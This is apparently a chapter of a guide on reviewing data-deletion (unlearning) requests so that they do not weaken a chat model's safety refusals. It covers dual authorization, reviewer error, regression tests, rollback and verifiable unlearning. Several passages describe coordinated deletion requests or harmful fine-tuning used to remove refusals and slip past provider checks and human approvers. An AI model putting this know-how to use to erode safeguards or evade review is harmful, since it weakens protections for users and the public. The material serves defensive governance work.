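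### From arrival to decision

Take the twenty contractors who leave after a pay dispute and each ask the company to delete 500 refusals. Together they exceed the cumulative limit, so the system opens one case for all twenty and stops anything from reaching the weights. The reviewers then see a file like this one:

| Part of the file | The contractors' case |
|---|---|
| Requesters | 20 former contractors with confirmed identities, who sent near-identical letters within two days |
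| Claimed right | Privacy law in all 20 cases, and a contract clause on withdrawing work in eight |
| Records | 10,000 refusals, all found in the safety training data by identifier |
| Share of the protected set | 10% of all refusals, and 40% of those about poisons (1,200 of 3,000) |
| Earlier deletions since the last approved test | 0.6% of refusals |
| Possible changes | Stored records, the next training run, or the current weights (with the method and settings) |
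| Predicted effect on safety | A range, how the company estimated it, and the hazards it hasn't tested |
| Deadline | 19 days left |

Approval requests often leave out the information a reviewer needs. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes AI agents that ask "Allow this action?" and give no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems AI agents caused with users' files, and in 31 of them the prompts gave the user too little information to judge the action. One type of prompt looked like a routine set-up command, but approving it let a script run whatever code it contained. A deletion request that reads only "Approve privacy job 4471" would be just as hard to judge.

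The reviewers should also be able to open the records themselves, but reading a few at random is a weak check. If 100 of the 10,000 items were hostile, a random sample of 30 would include at least one only 26% of the time, and a reviewer would have to read about 300 to reach 95%. Software should therefore compare every item with the protected set and put the matches at the top of the file.

The privacy reviewer decides first. Suppose she finds that the eight contracts let the people who signed them withdraw their work, and that the other twelve people are entitled only to deletion of their account details and, in time, of the labels linking them to their refusals. That reduces the case from 10,000 refusals to 4,000, or 4% of the total and 16% of those about poisons.

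The safety reviewer then decides how the company can delete those 4,000 with the least damage. He might approve leaving them out of the next training run once replacements exist, but reject unlearning them from the current model. He should not be able to deny the eight contractors their right, and the privacy reviewer should not be able to approve a change to the weights. If she concludes that the contracts require unlearning now and he considers it unsafe, the case should go to a named senior manager with legal advice.

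One privacy reviewer can approve erasing stored records. A second approver is worth the delay when a job would change the current weights and either involves the protected set or exceeds a bulk limit. A second approver is also worth the delay for changes to the protected set or the limits, because anyone who could raise a limit alone could avoid the second approval.

### Refusals and appeals

Under Article 12(4) of the GDPR, a company that refuses a request must give its reasons within a month of receiving it. It must also tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court. A California business must also explain the basis for a denial, and it must still delete any data the exception doesn't cover.

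In a useful letter to the twelve contractors, the company would say what it deleted, what it kept, and that the remaining refusals contain no information about them. It should leave out the counts from the register, because telling a stranger that only five examples protect the model on a particular hazard would show them where a deletion could do the most damage.

Neither law requires an appeal inside the company, but offering one costs much less than a regulator's investigation. Somebody who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal. Another privacy specialist should handle a dispute about rights, but if a contractor says the company matched her to somebody else's records, the reviewer mainly needs to look up the records again. The company shouldn't require people to finish its appeal before complaining to a regulator.

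### Dual authorization

Dual authorization is the rule that two people must approve an action before it runs. Its best-known description is in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Control AC-3(2) requires an organisation to enforce dual authorization for privileged commands or other actions that it chooses, to reduce the risk from insiders. CP-9(7) covers the deletion of backups and requires two people with the expertise to determine whether the deletion complies with the organisation's policies. CM-5(4) covers changes to parts of a system that the organisation chooses. According to myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, which reproduces the text, both people must be able to tell whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved, and both are accountable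 for it.

CM-5(4), the dual-authorization control, fits unlearning well. Because it requires both approvers to have relevant expertise, the second approval can't come from a busy manager who signs off without evaluating the change.

NIST adds that organisations should consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety requires an immediate response. A company may want two approvals before it uses unlearning to remove a model's refusals, but it should let one person on duty take a dangerous model out of service at any hour.

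Storage and cloud companies already sell this kind of control. NetApp's *Learn about ONTAP multi-admin verification* describes a setting that turns an administrator's attempt to delete a volume or a snapshot (a saved copy of the data) into a request, which at least one other designated administrator must approve before the deletion can run. NetApp intends the setting to stop "compromised, malicious, or inexperienced administrators". Changing the list of approvers or the rules also requires approval.

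Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* describes a safeguard in Azure Backup that requires the person who runs the backups to get temporary permission from a separate security administrator for certain critical operations. Customers can waive this requirement for deleting backup data, but not for removing the safeguard itself. *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup* explains that without the second person's approval, someone with a backup administrator's credentials could stop the backups and delete the data immediately.

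Amazon's cloud division introduced approval by several people for isolated backup vaults, to help customers recover their data after an accident or attack has cut off access (AWS, 2025). A team of approvers authorises sharing the backups with a clean recovery account, so no one can do this alone. Since May 2026, each approver has also had to enter a six-digit code sent to their registered email address (AWS, 2026). This makes a stolen password less useful, unless whoever stole it can also read the approver's email.

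These products also have limits that would matter for unlearning. Microsoft notes that its control covers operations on the backups, not on the original data. In the same way, requiring two signatures on every unlearning job would not stop an engineer from changing the weights through an ordinary fine-tuning job, so an AI company should apply the rule to any process that can replace the deployed model. NetApp advises against using its control for heavily automated work, because every automated task would wait for a person. A company that automatically processes thousands of small deletions would have to reserve dual authorization for the few that involve the protected set.

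Microsoft's design also gives the backup administrator permission for a period, during which they could presumably perform other critical operations. Unlearning would be safer if both people signed the exact forget set, model version and settings, and the system refused any job that differed from what they signed.

### What a second approver can miss

A second approver can stop a lone saboteur or someone who has stolen one engineer's password. An approver who looks at the records can also catch an honest mistake, such as a script that selected every record from one supplier. The check fails if the requester and the approver collude. NIST suggests rotating the duty among several people to reduce this risk, but a small company may have only three people who understand both unlearning and safety training. Junior staff may also approve whatever their manager has already signed.

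A subtler failure occurs when both people rely on the same misleading summary. Suppose each reviewer misses a share *q* of dangerous requests, and let ρ be the correlation between their mistakes. The chance that both miss the same request is

$$q^2 + \rho\,q(1-q)$$

Suppose two reviewers check each deletion request and either can block it. If each misses 20% of harmful requests and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 4%. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 12%, and with a correlation of 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed. A second reviewer can also block more harmless requests. If each wrongly blocks 5% of them and their mistakes are independent, nearly 10% would be blocked.

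Fan and colleagues found that multiple-choice evaluations often overstate how successful unlearning is and miss changes in the text a model writes freely. If the file's prediction about safety came from a multiple-choice score, that summary could lead two careful reviewers to approve a model that had become much more willing to write harmful answers.

The company can make the two approvers less likely to share the same mistake by having the second review the records before seeing the summary or the first approver's decision. It can also base the predicted effect of the deletion on two different measurements. Both steps take time, and a second approver who repeats the whole review takes as long as the first.

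### How well people review

Some of the most direct evidence comes from programming assistants that ask users for permission before running commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

A test with deliberately dangerous commands is more informative. According to Hyrax, a blog that relays Anthropic's results, the testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. These results call for some caution because Anthropic was promoting the classifier as a replacement for manual approval. But the decline within a session fits the idea that repetition wears people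 down, and software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the assistant's proposed plans. People may read plans more carefully because they are longer and less frequent than command prompts, or they may disagree with plans more often. A bulk deletion case is more like a plan than a command prompt, as long as reviewers don't get too many cases.

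Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammogram cases with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists normally rated 79.7% of cases correctly, but only 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

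The effect is sometimes much smaller. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the military academy at West Point. Wrong AI advice led 9.0% of the public and 3.9% of the cadets to the wrong answer, and both groups more often rejected correct advice. The experiment did not measure whether people noticed what the advice left out. Omissions may be the greater danger for deletion requests, because a dangerous item that the classifier misses has no warning beside it.

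It is unclear which of these results best predicts a safety reviewer's performance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent where experts did tasks from their own work. That is encouraging for a company with trained reviewers, although the radiologists were also experts reading mammograms.

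None of these experiments involved deletion requests, so they can't provide an error rate for unlearning reviews, but a company could measure its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) used a design that would be easy to adapt. It divided 80 volunteers among four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions by an AI agent. Two versions contained the same facts, but one listed them chronologically and the other organised them around their cumulative consequences. In a test of deletion reviews, one group of reviewers could see a list of recent requests, and another could see the total share of each hazard's examples that those requests had removed.

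A simpler check is to put invented dangerous requests into the real queue and count how many the reviewers stop. The system must prevent these jobs from running even if a reviewer approves them. A small test gives only a rough estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If they caught 18 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

### The staff this takes

If a company receives 10,000 deletion requests in a month, sends 1% of them to reviewers, and spends 45 minutes on each case across both reviews, the 100 cases take 75 hours, or about half of one person's working month. If a fifth of the cases also need 30 minutes from a second approver, the total rises by 10 hours.

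At an escalation rate of 5%, 500 cases would require 375 hours of review, or about two and a half full-time jobs before any second approvals. A company that kept review time at 75 hours would have nine minutes for each case. Every bulk request might then appear to have had a human review, though the reviewers had time to read little more than the summary.

If the reviewers spent 45 minutes on each case instead, they would need five months to finish one month's cases, and new ones would keep arriving. A lower trigger can therefore make the review worse unless the company also hires more reviewers. At the volume OpenAI reported for 2024, about 63,000 requests a month, reviewing 1% would take about 470 hours a month and reviewing 5% about 2,350. But most of those requests probably concerned accounts and chat histories, so a sensible trigger would escalate far fewer than 1%.

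*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop", who approves each decision, from one "on the loop", who monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong. Only the escalated cases need a person in the loop. For the other 9,900 requests, a person on the loop could check a small random sample each month, which would also show whether the triggers were missing requests that should be escalated.

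### Deadlines, and deleting the record first

A 45-minute review fits easily into the GDPR's one month or California's 45 days, even without an extension. California's period starts when the request arrives, even if the company hasn't yet verified who sent it. Waiting uses up more of the time than the review does. If a company collects requests for two weeks before processing them, a European case may have only about 16 days left when a reviewer first opens it.

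The company can reduce much of the time pressure by handling the stored record separately from the model. It can erase the record and block the data from future training within days, then take longer to decide whether to change the current weights. Erasing and blocking the data doesn't change the current model's refusals, but it leaves gaps in the data for the next training run, and the safety reviewer should see those gaps before the run begins.

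Gradient ascent and NPO need the text of the forget set, so a company can't use them once it has erased every copy. It could keep a locked copy until the review is over, but then it hasn't finished deleting the data. Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person have their data stored without further use in some disputes, such as while the company checks whether its reasons for using the data outweigh the person's objection, but this doesn't cover every deletion request. Retraining without the record avoids the problem because it doesn't need the record's text.

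Regulators may or may not accept the split, depending largely on whether they think the model itself contains the person's data. If it doesn't, erasing the record may complete the request. Otherwise, the legal deadline presumably applies to the model as well, and a reviewer's workload would be a weak justification for missing it.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board said that models trained on personal data cannot always count as anonymous, and left regulators to judge each case. In their summary of the 2025 roundtable, Gray and Smith took no position on whether personal information exists within a model. California has gone further by recognizing in its privacy law, since 2025, that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. That recognition doesn't settle what a company must do to such a system, or how quickly.

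A filter on the model's answers can protect the person while the review continues. At least one expert at the roundtable objected to relying on filters because users can bypass them, and argued that what a model stores matters even if the model rarely reveals it. A company that splits the request should therefore tell the requester which deletions are finished and when it will decide about the model, and should not mark the request as complete until it has decided.

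## Running the deletion, testing the model and undoing damage

Once reviewers have approved a change to the weights, engineers should make it on a copy and leave the model in service alone. A sensible order of work is:

1. Store the current model with its filters and settings, and check that the stored version loads and works.
2. Run the approved deletion on a copy.
3. Test the copy against the stored model.
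4. Release the copy in stages, for instance to staff, then to 1% of users, then to everyone.
5. Keep the stored model until a fixed date, so that engineers can return to it if something goes wrong (a rollback).

A staged release mainly catches frequent faults, such as gibberish. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a harmful request and the 1% stage covers 100,000 conversations, only about ten will test the model's refusals, so the company has to find lost refusals in step 3.

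Engineers can also limit the damage while the deletion runs. In *PURGE*, Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues (2026) keep a frozen copy of the original model as a reference and stop unlearning if the error on the retain set exceeds a limit, set beforehand as a multiple of the initial error. On one image classifier this took under 200 seconds, about 13 times faster than retraining. They tested only small image models, and because the limit applies to average error, it could miss a loss of refusals. If refusals made up 1% of a retain set and began with the same error as everything else, a sixfold rise in their error would raise the overall error by only 5%, so a chat model would need a separate limit for refusals.

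Checking after the deletion that the model has forgotten the data, for example by asking it for Alice's old address, doesn't test whether it still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Unlearning should also leave the model's other abilities intact, a requirement Barez and colleagues call "locality". The locality tests they list for language models measure fluency, instruction-following and general knowledge, so a model could pass all of them even if it no longer refused dangerous requests.

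### A safety regression test

A safety regression test compares a model's safety behaviour before and after a change. It needs at least three sets of prompts:

- Harmful requests, sorted by hazard. The company should count refusals, harmful answers and broken answers separately.
- Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. Without these, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.
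- Ordinary tasks in writing, mathematics and programming, to measure general ability.

The company should decide on the largest acceptable change for each set before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, someone facing a legal deadline the next day will find reasons to accept a loss of four percentage points.

Safety scores also vary by chance, since a chat model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined whether such scores are repeatable in 150 fine-tuned versions of two base models, looking at randomness in the answers, random seeds in training and the length of training. A company should therefore test both models several times with the same settings before attributing a small difference to the deletion.

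The choice of prompts is another source of chance. Suppose a company uses 300 harmful requests, 30 for each of ten hazards, which is the size of the benchmark in the KAIST experiments. The stored model declines 285 of them and the changed model 276, so the refusal rate falls from 95% to 92%. The standard error of the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on *n* prompts, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

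The standard error here is 2.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so the true change could be anything from a gain of one point to a loss of seven.

The results for each hazard may be clearer. If all nine lost refusals concern poisons, where the count falls from 29 out of 30 to 20, the loss is 30 percentage points, with an interval from roughly 12 to 48. But checking ten hazards, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time when nothing had changed. The company could cut the risk to 0.5% for each hazard, and the result for poisons would still count as a real loss.

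The next table shows the smallest drop from a 95% refusal rate that each test size can detect. A drop counts as detectable if the test would find it four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The figures come from the usual approximation, which is rough for 30 prompts.

| Harmful prompts | Smallest detectable loss |
|---|---|
| 30 | 23 points |
| 300 | 5.4 points |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points |
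| 3,000 | 1.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points |

Detecting a loss of one point would take about 6,400 prompts. That may be worth the effort for a popular model, because if users sent it 100,000 harmful requests a day, a one-point loss would mean it answered 1,000 more of them each day. The prompts also have to differ in substance, since testing a hundred rewordings of one question reveals little more than testing the question once.

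The formula treats the two runs as separate samples. If both models are given the same prompts, the company can also count the prompts on which the outcome changed. Suppose nine refusals became answers and no answers became refusals. If changes in the two directions were equally likely, the chance of all nine going that way would be 1 in 512. This count can reveal a loss that is unclear from the two overall rates.

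If the company released any model that showed no statistically significant loss, a small test could also make a damaged model easy to approve. It is safer to require evidence that the loss is below the limit. If the limit is two points, the upper end of the confidence interval for the loss should be below two. With 300 prompts, two identical scores of 285 wouldn't meet this standard when treated as separate samples, because the loss could still be as large as 2.9 points (at one-sided 95% confidence). The company would need about 650 prompts.

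Automated auditors may eventually help detect deliberate damage. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), an AI agent caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning at a false-positive rate of 1%, but it struggled to detect subtle, unintended losses of safety.

### Checks in a commercial service

Providers of fine-tuning services have also had to test changed models. Song and colleagues, citing OpenAI's reports, write that as of 2025 its service checked the customer's data before training, tested the model after training, and checked the model's answers during use. In their experiment, the changed GPT-4o passed the first two checks even though it gave about twice as many harmful answers as before. It is unclear what limit the second check applied. A limit on the model's test score could let such a model through, while a limit on the change in that score might stop it.

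OpenAI is now closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only customers that had used a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days have been able to start a job, and nobody will be able to from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they came from. The post-training test probably still existed this spring, since a user complained about errors in a check called "refusals_v3" in the title of a May 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum. Microsoft has described similar stages for fine-tuning on its Azure cloud, where it screens the training data and then simulates conversations with the trained model before the customer can deploy it.

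In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that one model had passed OpenAI's safety tests but a second, trained on the same data with the same settings, had failed. Someone replied that the cause was a fault OpenAI had since fixed. One complaint is weak evidence, but it illustrates why scores from different times can be hard to compare. If the test has changed since the company last used it, the old score can't be compared with a new one, so the company should run the stored model and the changed one through the same version of the test.

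### Losing knowledge that nobody asked to delete

A regression test covers only what its designers thought to include, and unlearning can damage things that seem unrelated to the request. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, trace this to overlap between a model's internal patterns. A language model represents more concepts than it has separate directions for, so its patterns for two unrelated concepts can partly coincide, and unlearning that alters one also alters the other. Someone could exploit this by requesting permitted deletions that also damage something else, and ordinary users could cause the same damage by accident.

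The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two unlearning methods (gradient ascent and NPO), and questions about general facts, medical terms and social groups. Another model graded each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score for things nobody had asked to delete fell by 0.331 when the deleted items had a strong overlap, and by 0.052 when the same number of items were chosen at random. After unlearning, one model described Australia as a science fiction film from 2008. Running fewer unlearning passes reduced this damage but left more of the knowledge that was meant to be deleted.

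A reviewer would struggle to predict such damage from the wording of a request, because the overlapping names shared few letters and were only moderately similar in meaning. Under the proposed defence, the company keeps a list of protected items that it wants the model to go on knowing. Before a deletion, it compares the model's internal patterns for the requested items with those for the protected ones, and marks the protected items that overlap as at risk.

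After the deletion, it trains the model on the at-risk items again. Because the patterns overlap, this could also revive the deleted knowledge. Let $g_V$ be the gradient of the error on the at-risk items and $g_U$ the gradient of the error on the requested ones. The defence replaces $g_V$ with

$$g_V - \max\left(0,\; \frac{g_V \cdot g_U}{\lVert g_U\rVert^2}\right) g_U$$

which takes out the part of each training step that would also teach the model the deleted items. If the two gradients already point in opposing directions, the formula leaves $g_V$ unchanged. Further terms push the overlapping patterns apart, keep the requested items suppressed and preserve unrelated knowledge.

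For Llama, averaging the paper's results over the three subjects and two unlearning methods gives these scores:

| Knowledge tested | Before deletion | After deletion | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected items, which nobody asked to delete | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Items requested for deletion | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unrelated items | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The repair restored most of the protected knowledge. It also reversed about two fifths of the requested deletion, which a company with a legal duty to delete might not be able to accept. On Qwen, the repair brought back very little of the deleted material, but the deletion had been weak, lowering the score for the requested items only from 0.82 to 0.66.

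Li and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of asking the changed Llama about the protected items and repairing whatever it got wrong. Asking only "What is X?" missed 25 to 35% of the at-risk items, depending on the subject. Asking three kinds of question reduced this to between 5 and 18%. Some of the missed items may not have been damaged, since the first step of the defence only predicts which ones will be. Still, a regression test that uses only one kind of question will probably miss some real losses.

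All these scores measure factual knowledge, not refusals. The paper includes one example of a lost refusal, from a single run. The original Llama refused to help a spammer present Nintendo as a medical technology company, the changed one complied, and the repaired one corrected the claim. The changed model may have complied only because it had lost the information about what Nintendo was. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same comparison of internal patterns can predict which refusals a deletion will damage, although a company with a protected set already has the examples needed for that test.

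### Three ways to repair a model

The tests may show that a deletion has damaged the model's refusals. The company can then discard the copy, or return to the stored model if it has already released the copy. It can repeat safety training on the changed model, or retrain without the deleted data and with all the safety data it may still use. The speeds in this comparison are rough guesses for a large chat model:

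| Repair | Speed | Effect on refusals | Effect on the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Minutes to hours | Restores them as they were | Reverses it |
| Repeated safety training | Days to weeks | Restores many, perhaps unevenly | Could revive some of the deleted knowledge |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Teaches them again from the remaining safety data | Preserves it |

Retraining is the cleanest repair, but Song and colleagues cite an estimate of 90 days and $78.4 million for training GPT-4. If the deleted data came from the last stage of training, repeating only that stage from a saved copy of the model would cost much less.

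Further training can repair a damaged model well, at least if it is an image classifier. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025), in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?*, set aside about 30% of their training images as spares. They unlearned 25 images, then trained the model further on the remaining images. Most versions of this training also used the spares that looked most like the deleted images. On CIFAR-10, one unlearning method had lowered accuracy from 91.5% to 66.8%. In the best version, one pass of further training raised it to 90.1% and three passes raised it to 91.4%, slightly above the accuracy of a model retrained from scratch.

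The spares probably account for only part of the recovery, because in two of the six longer repairs the remaining images worked best alone. Recovery was also incomplete in a harder test on handwritten digits, where a deletion lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 11.7%. Five passes with similar spares raised it to at most 87.7%, while randomly chosen spares raised it to 92.7%.

Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge the paradox that replacing deleted data with similar data brings back some of what the deletion removed. For refusals this is an advantage, since the company wants the behaviour back without the requester's text. It could keep a few refusals about each hazard out of training and train on them after a deletion. The company would then be paying writers for refusals that the model in service wouldn't learn from unless a deletion made them necessary.

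Repeated safety training needs the same tests as the deletion. It may restore refusals about common hazards but not rare ones, or make the model refuse harmless questions. It also has one lasting benefit, because refusals were harder to unlearn in the Princeton experiments when safety training came last.

Repeating safety training also takes time and a lot of computing power. Song and colleagues expect companies to do it only occasionally, while deletion requests are urgent because the model may be revealing somebody's private information. If a company releases the changed model before repairing it, users will have a model with weakened refusals until the next round of safety training. The company could instead keep the old model in service, with a filter for the requester's data, while it repairs and tests the changed copy. The requester's data would then remain in the old model's weights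 until the repaired copy is ready.

### When a rollback brings data back

A rollback restores whatever influence the deleted data had on the weights. If the law required the company to remove that influence, rolling back could break the law, and even storing an unused copy of the earlier model might count as keeping the data. The extent of these duties is as unsettled for stored models as for deployed ones.

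A rollback also reverses every other deletion in the same batch. If one request in a batch of 300 caused the damage, the rollback would put the other 299 people's data back in the model. Saving a copy of the model after smaller groups of requests would reduce the number of people affected. The storage is affordable (a model with 405 billion weights takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight), but the developer must protect every copy and eventually destroy it.

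In an emergency, the company could restore the stored model and immediately filter its answers to block the data of everyone whose deletion this had reversed. It would then repeat the harmless deletions and leave out the job that caused the damage. To repeat them by gradient ascent or NPO, it would have to keep a locked copy of the forget set until it was satisfied that the new model was undamaged. Keeping that copy for days is easier to defend than keeping it for months, so the most thorough tests should come before the release.

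Ordinary backups have a similar weakness. If engineers restore last month's training database after a fault, they also restore the records the company has erased since then, so they need a list of those records to erase them again before the next training run. A rollback also cannot retrieve harmful answers that users have already received or weights that somebody has downloaded.

### Records and proofs

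The company needs a record of each deletion job, both to find out what went wrong and to answer an auditor, but the record shouldn't preserve the data it was supposed to delete:

| Keep in the log | Leave out |
|---|---|
| Request and record numbers, the right that applied, and who approved the job | Copies of passports or other proof of identity |
| Hashes of the forget set and retain set | The text of the deleted examples |
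| Model versions before and after, the method, its settings and the random seed | A second copy of the old weights |
| Test version, limits fixed beforehand, and scores for each hazard | Answers in which the model repeats the deleted data |
| Dates of each release stage, any rollback, and the destruction of the stored model | Personal details that the case doesn't need |

Test transcripts can contain the data that was meant to be deleted, which is easy to overlook. To check that a model has forgotten somebody's address, a tester asks for it, and if the deletion has failed, the address ends up in the log. It would be enough for the log to record that the deletion failed, without the address.

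The log should use keyed hashes for guessable data such as phone numbers. These mix a secret key into the calculation, so nobody without the key can test guesses against them. The company can store the key apart from the log and destroy the key when it no longer needs to check the hashes. Somebody has to decide when that is, and a reasonable time would be after the affected models have been retired and the period for complaints has ended.

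A log still requires an outsider to trust the company that wrote it. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, assume that the company may be dishonest, for instance because it wants to save the cost of unlearning. Inspecting the weights can't settle the matter, because training with and without a record can produce identical weights. The company instead has to publish two kinds of cryptographic proof:

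1. When it trains the model or adds data, it proves that the model came from a particular dataset through a procedure that everyone agreed on.
2. When it deletes a record, it proves that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure and that the record is no longer in the training set.

The proofs are short, and checking one takes far less work than repeating the training. They also have to cover every later update, or the company could delete a record and then add it back. Eisenhofer and colleagues implemented the system for linear regression, logistic regression and simple neural networks, all far smaller than a chat model.

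The scheme assumes that the company has already authenticated the requester. It gives each record a unique identifier, so a dishonest company could put the same text back under a new one. A public log of all added data could in principle expose this, but similar text in the log wouldn't prove dishonesty, because an honest user might have submitted it. If the agreed procedure is approximate, the proof shows only that the procedure ran, and some of the record's influence may remain.

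The proofs don't show how the model behaves. A company could unlearn 5,000 refusals and publish a valid proof that it had done so correctly. An auditor who wants to know whether the model is still safe needs the regression test results, and preferably enough access to rerun the test.
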